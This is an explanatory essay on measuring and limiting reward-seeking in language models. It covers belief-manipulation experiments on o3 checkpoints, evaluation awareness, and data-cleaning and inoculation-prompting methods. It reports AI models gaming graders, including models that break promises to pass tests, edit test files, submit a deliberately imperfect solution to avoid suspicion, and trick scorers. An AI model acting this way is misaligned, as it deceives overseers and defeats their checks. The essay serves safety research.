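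They began with three choices of programming style in which neither option is better. A Python program can build a list with a one-line expression, called a comprehension, or with an explicit loop. It can put text in single or double quotes. It can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first one.

At first the researchers changed one belief at a time, but could not interpret the results. They had trained test models to please different authorities, but the models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. The same could happen with graders, since a model that learns that graders reward comprehensions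 may conclude that users like them.

In the experiment, two copies of each model learned opposite beliefs. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions and the second writes loops, neither can be doing it to please users.

The experiments used four authorities:

- The grader, an automatic process that scores code during OpenAI's reinforcement learning.
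- Users, meaning the worldwide community of developers who program with language models.
- OpenAI's leadership, which stands for the developer's wishes.
- European law, in the form of invented regulations such as a "Digital Code Clarity Act". This was a control, because the researchers expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

For each authority and preference, they described a world in which the authority had that preference. A language model split the description into separate facts and expanded these into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one document, a European aviation agency requires explicit loops in all certified software. Each copy then trained on two of these collections, about 20 million tokens in total, by ordinary next-word prediction. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, not how AI models respond,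 because a model might otherwise just imitate the AI models described.

### The log-odds gap

Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behavior differed between the two copies. For a feature such as comprehensions, let *R*₁ be the share of programs that contain the feature when the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the opposite. Let *R*₂ be the share when the preferences are swapped. Then:

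gap = ln(*R*₁ ÷ (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ ÷ (1 − *R*₂))

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 40%. The odds are 4 for the first copy and 2/3 for the second, so the gap in log odds is ln 6, or about 1.8. A positive gap means the grader's preference has more influence than the other authority's. A gap of zero may mean that both have equal influence or that the model ignores both.

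The researchers used odds because percentages can't move far when they are close to 0 or 100. A rise from 90% to 99% is only nine points, but it multiplies the odds by 11. They also slightly adjusted every rate so a feature that always or never appeared wouldn't produce an infinite gap.

### Models with a known aim

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, all the gaps favored the authority that the version had learned to please. When the documents said the grader and users wanted different things, for example, the two copies of the grader-pleasing version differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions.

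The measure was less reliable on three other sets of coding tasks. It still identified the versions that pleased graders and leadership, but the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this more to that version than to the measure, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. The user-pleasing version had still moved towards users compared with the original model, as it should have. A change in the gap from one model to a related one is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in either model.

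These test models also may not resemble the models they stand in for. Each learned its aims from a few thousand examples, which Højmark and colleagues think probably taught it surface patterns instead of deep preferences.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. This training was meant to improve the model's capabilities, and no checkpoint had received safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

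On average, the gap in favor of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between the other three authorities changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become more willing to follow any authority in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

The increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a standard set of programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma, some gaps grew and others may have shrunk. The estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown on the ethical dilemmas was only 17%. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results varied across tasks.

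These results are stronger evidence about whose approval a model follows than about whether it tracks goodness. A model that cares about users might write loops because users prefer them, but loops are otherwise neither good nor bad.

### Keeping a promise

Another experiment concerned honesty instead of style. A model had to complete a programming task with a file-editing tool that required administrator rights. A supervisor granted those rights only if the model promised never to use the tool, so the model had to either break its promise or fail the task.

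Some copies learned, from documents, that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what it takes while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke its promise.

| What the model learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

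Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint (a gap of about 0.7) and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one (a gap of about 4.2).

A model that keeps promises because breaking them is wrong would have a low rate of broken promises in both rows. A model that follows the leadership would have a higher rate in the second row than in the first. The late checkpoint fit neither pattern. Its behavior matches what a rule for predicting this grader's approval would produce.

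The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, as though it already expected graders to reward finished tasks, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. But it mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who saw only that behavior might conclude that the model valued honesty.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats every broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, that an honest refusal would fail them, and that it should therefore make the promise and use the tool anyway.

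The documents describe situations much like this one, so we learn less from the experiment about conflicts the documents hadn't prepared the model for. But the same copies showed a similar pattern in a test where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators. In that test, changing the belief had little effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

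### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Redwood Research supplied one version each of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Both versions had trained on programming tasks where the reward depended on passing tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files.

Højmark and colleagues compared each cheating model with its original on the short Python tasks. They measured how far the use of comprehensions shifted towards the grader's preference, averaged over the three authorities opposed to the grader. This shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The difference is consistent with what Redwood's researchers had already noticed, that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster.

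The documents never mention editing test files. Learning only that trick would give a model no reason to respond more to a grader's preferences about comprehensions, so these models had probably learned something broader. This fits the earlier argument that thinking about the grader can spread across tasks in a way that a particular trick can't.

### Other reasons the gap could grow

The most serious alternative explanation is that later checkpoints recall the documents better while they work. All four checkpoints could state the grader's preferences when asked directly. But in their written reasoning on programming tasks, later checkpoints generally mentioned the documents' claims more often, and nearly all those mentions were about the grader. On ten of the task sets, about 1% of the early checkpoint's longest pieces of reasoning mentioned any of the claims, compared with about 11% of the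 late checkpoint's.

To control for this, the researchers kept only the attempts in which a model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The average gap in favor of the grader still grew, with an estimated probability of at least 99.7% against each opponent. But this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on those ten task sets, and sometimes none, so the comparison depends on a small and unusual sample.

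Better recall may also explain part of the effect. If reinforcement learning reinforces a model's thoughts about graders, the model should recall facts about graders more easily. Or a model that has become better at programming may associate programming with code graders more than with users or company leaders. Højmark and colleagues suggest pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely associated with programming, but they haven't done so.

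A model's aims can also affect recall. After learning that European law preferred comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership preferred loops, the leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b correctly stated the law's preference only 27% of the time. When trained only on the documents about the law, it was right every time. In some of its wrong answers, the model recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's, reasoning that the leadership would want this. Low recall therefore doesn't always mean that a model failed to learn a fact.

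The training could have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers didn't compare the trained models with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. They also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked.

### When the model recognizes the test

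Højmark and colleagues also tried putting the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of in documents, which takes far fewer resources. When they instructed a model to please one authority above all others, the prompt-only test correctly identified that authority. It also showed that both the early and the late o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but it didn't consistently show that the late one leaned further. The early checkpoint had the larger gaps when the preferences were in the system or developer instructions.

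The problem is probably that a prompt with an explicit conflict between a grader and a user looks like a test of loyalty. A reward-seeker that recognizes the test may side with the user because it expects the real grader to reward that choice, and the result then looks like evidence that it cares about users. In one transcript, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 wrote about the stated preferences: "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

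A small change to the prompt reversed GPT-5.5's result. With the preferences in the user's message, the model leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in the two comparisons. It leaned slightly away from the grader in both after the researchers added a short label that tends to make models think about being tested.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. Metagaming became more common during the same o3 training. They warn that models' awareness that they are being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. This awareness also makes the results of safety training harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that training against scheming cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but cautioned that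 the model may also have become better at recognizing evaluations.

The two methods therefore disagree about the same o3 checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues trust the document experiments partly because the result matches their expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't independent evidence that the method works. A better reason to trust these experiments is that their prompts contain no stated conflict for a model to recognize. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps in the prompt test whether or not it was more reward-seeking.

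Models might also learn to recognize that the documents are fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 attempts for signs that a model suspected the new facts were fake and found one, though such a search can't detect doubts a model doesn't write down. In a discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a summary posted to a forum, one of the researchers expected that simply training on fake documents might not work on more capable models. The researcher thought even current models could probably learn to notice false facts if developers trained them to.

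### Safety training and human raters

According to a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the o3 that OpenAI released scored lower than the two o3 checkpoints on a small test of reasoning about reward, possibly because of safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw this reasoning increase again when further capabilities training followed safety training, although they haven't studied this closely. Safety training may therefore reduce reward-seeking, or only hide it, and later training may bring it back. Safety training also doesn't guarantee that a model will side with users, since the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

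The grader described in the documents was an automatic process that scores code, not a person. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and they mostly used short programming tasks. A model might reason about automatic graders when it writes code without ever reasoning about human raters when it gives advice. Testing for the approval-predicting rule in its original form would require documents about what human raters notice and overlook, and a model trained on those raters' judgments.

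The evidence that reward-seeking grows also comes from a single training run. Nobody seems to have published a replication. Apollo Research has released the documents, so other researchers can use them on open-weight models, but only OpenAI can repeat the experiment on the o3 checkpoints.

### Signs of the grader in other models

Reward-seeking also appears in models whose beliefs were not changed. On tasks designed to bring it out, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one case, the late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number but data attached to the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones.

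Højmark and colleagues collect similar examples from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report on the behavior and risks of its models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its work to fit. Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

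A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its thoughts about its grader. For Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between tasks where cheating was easier and tasks where it was harder, and the difference grew during training.

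Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects behavior by steering Fable 5 against it, altering the network's activity along the relevant direction while the model worked. The model's reward fell, so the awareness was helping it score well. But passages from the system card quoted in the forum discussion describe the effects as mostly superficial: the model dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behavior. This is some evidence against the most worrying interpretation, that the model behaved well mainly because it thought about being graded, since weakening that thought should then have made its behavior much worse. However, steering may have left part of the awareness intact.

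A model can also think about its grader without cheating it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique of the work on metagaming, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's own finding that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the training they studied. They also write that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

Other cases involve actions as well as thoughts. In tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. METR recorded the highest rate of detected cheating it had seen in a public model on that test setup. OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR and Redwood Research found that during the incident the agents spent days trying to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats (summarized in Greenblatt 2026,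 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Agents that care about their score might do this, but so might agents with a trained habit of looking for exploits. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to change what the agents believe about the scorer and see whether they still try to trick it.

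## Removing rater errors from the training data

If raters never made predictable mistakes, a model would earn no more reward by predicting their approval than by doing good work, and the strongest pressure towards pursuing approval would disappear. Developers might therefore try to remove rater errors from the feedback before training a model on it.

Clean data only restores the tie, returning the fraction in the odds formula to exactly 1, so the outcome depends on inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues gave this as one reason for leaving data errors to an appendix of their ELK report. Developers probably have to change the training method anyway, and until they do, they can't say how many mistakes the new method would tolerate. Christiano and colleagues also thought errors looked easier to fix than a bad inductive bias. Yudkowsky, by contrast, treats errors as the main obstacle in his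 strawberry argument. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that even perfect raters may be too expensive to consult on every output, in which case a policy can still exploit the mistakes of a reward model trained on their judgments.

### Penalizing only clear mistakes

Suppose the SmartVault's reporter is trained to reproduce people's exact answers. People could have worded most of those answers differently, and a human simulator that predicts their arbitrary choices gets a lower loss than a direct translator that doesn't. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing each answer with an alternative and assigning a loss of 1 if a person is confident that the answer is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. If the data are close to perfect, an honest answer should always get a loss of 0.

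It is hard to tell when a reporter that answers in probabilities has made an error. If it gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and the diamond stays, it wasn't unambiguously wrong, since unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues suggest having the predictor pick one possible course of events at a time and asking the reporter about that one. Each answer is then right or wrong, and the share of "yes" answers over many picks gives the probability.

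For the coding assistant, this would stop a rater's taste in variable names from counting against honest work. It wouldn't help with the billing change, because the rater would confidently call the ugly version worse.

### Critics that make raters hesitate

Christiano and colleagues would deal with confident mistakes by training an AI critic to point out how a rater might be wrong. For example, the critic could generate a question about what the billing system does when the same payment request arrives twice. A rater who can't settle the question abstains, and the example adds nothing to the loss. Raters can abstain often, as long as enough cases remain where they are confident and right. Pointing out possible mistakes should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe, because it only has to identify where the two differ.

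In a footnote, they concede that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything. They hope that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a person, would prevent this, but don't go into details. If developers reward the critic for criticisms that raters find convincing, they are training it on approval too, and it may learn to raise only the faults that raters readily understand.

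Measurements from code review give a rough idea of how much a critic could help. The best review agent in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* caught 64.2% of the bugs that had slipped past human review. If raters wrongly approved 1% of programs and always heeded correct warnings, one such agent would cut the error rate to about 0.36%. Five would cut it to about 6 in 100,000 if their misses were independent, but they would probably miss many of the same bugs. The benchmark also didn't test whether a hurried rater would believe the agents' warnings.

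Abstaining also has a drawback. If raters abstain on every program that handles repeated payments, training no longer penalizes the model for being honest about double charges, but it doesn't reward that honesty either.

### How few errors would be few enough

The error rate that developers can tolerate depends on how many examples they need. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, Christiano and colleagues say, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is clearly tolerable. If training takes a billion examples, the rate has to be about 1 in a billion. Both figures assume that developers want to collect the whole dataset without a single mistake. With *N* examples and an error rate of *ε*, the chance of managing this is about

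*e*⁻ᴺᵋ

which is 37% if *ε* is exactly 1 ÷ *N*, and 90% if it is a tenth of that.

A method that learns from fewer examples can therefore tolerate more rater error, as long as it doesn't favor the human simulator. But Christiano and colleagues expect an honest reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where the reporter is complicated compared with the predictor.

Demanding no mistakes at all may be too strict if training already leans towards honesty. In an earlier toy example, honest translation took 200 extra bits and simulating the rater took 1,000, which gives honesty a lead of 800 bits. A rule that knows how often raters err, but not where, loses roughly this many bits to *k* predictable mistakes among *N* labels:

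*k* × (log₂(*N* ÷ *k*) + 1.44)

With 100,000 labels, the lead offsets 66 mistakes, or about 7 in 10,000. With a billion labels, it offsets only 30, or 3 in 100 million. An ideal learner therefore tolerates fewer mistakes as developers collect more data of the same quality. The margin under gradient training could be much wider, but only experiments could show by how much.

Ordinary human judgment is far from these rates. The hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before training. Some of those approvals were random slips, and evaluators free to abstain would have made fewer confident mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think even a rate of 1 in a billion may be achievable with realistic levels of care and paranoia, though perhaps not at an acceptable cost for every label.

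It would be hard to confirm that all rater errors had been removed. If auditors recheck *n* randomly chosen labels perfectly and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires rechecking 30,000 labels, which would take one person about fifteen years at an hour per label. Showing that it is below 1 in a billion requires rechecking 3 billion, more than the dataset contains.

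### Looking for the labels that matter

Christiano and colleagues suggest checking suspicious labels most carefully. If a few labels make the difference between an honest reporter and a simulator, developers may be able to find them automatically. To do this, they need held-out cases where the two reporters would give different answers. They can then use influence functions, which estimate from the gradient of the loss how much each training example affects the model's answers on those cases. Developers would discard or recheck the labels that push the model most strongly towards the simulator's answers.

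This method should work best on isolated errors. If raters have missed the same double charge a thousand times, removing one of those labels changes almost nothing, so none of them stands out. Developers could remove similar labels in groups, but they would have to guess what the mistakes have in common. The method also depends on training favoring the honest reporter once the bad labels are gone. If training favors the simulator anyway, there may be no bad labels to find.

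### Correcting for what the rater believed

Developers could also keep the mistaken ratings and reinterpret them. The evaluators who praised the robot hand believed it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré would therefore treat the praise as evidence that grasping the ball is good, not that putting a hand in front of the camera is good.

Suppose raters care whether a program charges each customer once and whether it is tidy, with unknown weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. They give 5 points to programs they believe have both features and 0 to those they believe have neither. Any two weights that add up to 5 fit these ratings. Then they give 4 points to an untidy program they believe charges correctly, so *w*₁ must be 4 and *w*₂ must be 1. The tidy billing change got 5 points because the raters believed it had both features, but it is only tidy, so it is worth 1. The ugly version charges correctly, so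 it is worth 4, even if the failing test convinced the raters that it had neither feature and they gave it 0.

Without the third program, the weights would have remained ambiguous. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs are varied enough that their linear span includes every combination of features that can actually occur.

The example also assumes somebody knows that the tidy version charges customers twice, and so is worth only 1 point. Lang and Forré start by assuming that developers know which features raters care about, to what extent each is truly present, and to what extent the raters believe it is. They accept that nobody can write all this down for a real person, and prove that a looser model is enough if it can express everything the exact one could. To build one, they suggest adapting a large pretrained model, whose internal features might translate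 into the ones people care about. That could work for the double charge if the network represents it, but developers would then be relying on knowledge in the network that they can't check, which is the problem ELK set out to solve. The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré leave testing it to future work.

### Cheating learned from perfect labels

Even if every label is correct, a model can learn to cheat from the way it arrived at the right answers. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) used programming problems that each had one wrong test case, which a program could pass only by treating it as a special case. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it did so 28% of the time. They then kept only the honest solutions for training. An AI judge did the first round of filtering, and a manual check found two or three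 cheats it had missed in a dataset of 146 examples, an error rate of 1–2% on a task where cheating is unusually easy to define.

The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions but removed the instruction that had encouraged cheating. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in, training on the same solutions made it cheat less.

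The written reasoning that came with each solution probably explains much of this. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong, though every program was honest. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the programs. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, had predicted that perfect labels might not be enough, because he thinks reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

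The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, cheating was more common than when the instruction stayed in. The researchers tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't believe this effect is why leading models cheat. They also agreed with readers that they should have tried training on the programs without the reasoning. If the reasoning is responsible, a rater who correctly approves every program could still reinforce thoughts about what the tests reward.

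### Permitting the flaw during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits flawed behavior, and remove it afterwards. They hope the model learns to misbehave when told to, rather than in general.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) tested this in four finetuning experiments. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat from training solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model cheated less on ordinary requests and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four prompt wordings, it did better than it had before any training.

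Their experiment on sycophancy bears more directly on the choice between two rules, because its labels contained no mistakes. The model learned to praise and confirm users' proposed solutions to math problems. The user was always right during training, so "agree with the user" and "check the answer" fit the data equally well. After ordinary training, the model also endorsed wrong solutions. Adding a sentence to the training prompts that said the user was right made the model less sycophantic later, for most versions of the sentence. The added sentence changed which rule the model learned without changing any label, so this method may help even when error-free data fits both rules.

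The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same prompt with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Prompts that brought out more of the flaw before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often fail to bring out the flaw they describe, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and they didn't test reinforcement learning.

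MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the broader misbehavior that can follow when a model learns to hack its rewards in Anthropic's production training environments. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting substantially reduced this misbehavior and that Anthropic has since used the method to train its models. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that after ordinary RLHF, a model that had learned to hack misbehaved only in some contexts.

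Dubiński and colleagues showed that inoculation can have the same result. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Inoculation mostly stopped this, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered the Hitler persona. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the persona.

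The danger was smaller in a test closer to Anthropic's training, where the model learned from its own outputs. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When given that prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own false answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's. Similar or opposite prompts had no such effect on the version trained on its own answers. Training on written reasoning also reduced the danger. These were finetuning experiments, so they don't show how often the problem would occur after reinforcement learning.

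Other studies also indicate that inoculation hides a flaw more than it prevents one. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, who developed the method independently, found in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that a prompt as simple as "You are evil" could bring the inoculated behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behavior when they put the network in a state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

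A user who innocently writes "make sure all the tests pass" might sound enough like the coding assistant's training prompt to bring the cheating back. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the prompt's wording with a newly invented token, which users are unlikely to imitate by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), system prompts containing the token still raised a misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51, and telling the model that it was not in the situation the token described often didn't help. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) was more successful at preventing hard-coded tests, but on the sycophancy task its models agreed with wrong answers more often than models inoculated with a written prompt.

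### The errors nobody finds

Developers can't correct an error, or permit it in a prompt, unless they know about it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) measured what happens when they miss some. It used the inoculation prompt only for examples that a filter had flagged as flawed. When the filter missed flawed examples, the flaw became more common in ordinary use at every error rate tested. Wrongly flagging clean examples made comparatively little difference, so such a filter should probably flag too much rather than too little.

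Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 labels contain predictable mistakes, and developers correct 900 of them. By the formula above, the penalty on an honest rule falls from about 8,100 bits to about 1,100, which still exceeds the 800-bit lead. Both the raters and the developers' checks missed the remaining 100 mistakes, so a model that learns to predict them has learned what the checks miss. Before the corrections, the model might have delivered a double charge that a careful audit would expose, but afterwards it would tend to misbehave only where the audit finds nothing wrong.

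Cleaning the data is probably still worthwhile. With fewer kinds of mistake in the data, a model is more likely to learn honesty with a few exceptions instead of a complete model of the rater. But good results on standard tests provide little evidence about the remaining exceptions. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when it was told to answer in a format that resembled code.

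Developers can get some warning by holding back some of the rater errors they know about. If they have found twenty kinds of error, they could correct the labels for fifteen and keep every example of the other five out of training. They could then test the finished model on those five, where they know both the right answer and the one raters would have given. These cases could also supply the disagreements needed for influence functions. Christiano and colleagues make the related suggestion of training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that it can't reliably predict what its evaluators are able to notice.

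If the model repeats the raters' mistakes on the five held-back kinds, it is probably predicting raters from its general knowledge of people. Correct answers are harder to interpret, because the model may be tracking goodness, may not know that raters make these mistakes, or may have learned from the fifteen corrections to predict the auditors instead. If developers respond to a failure by training on the held-back cases, they can no longer use those kinds of mistakes to test how the model behaves without such training.
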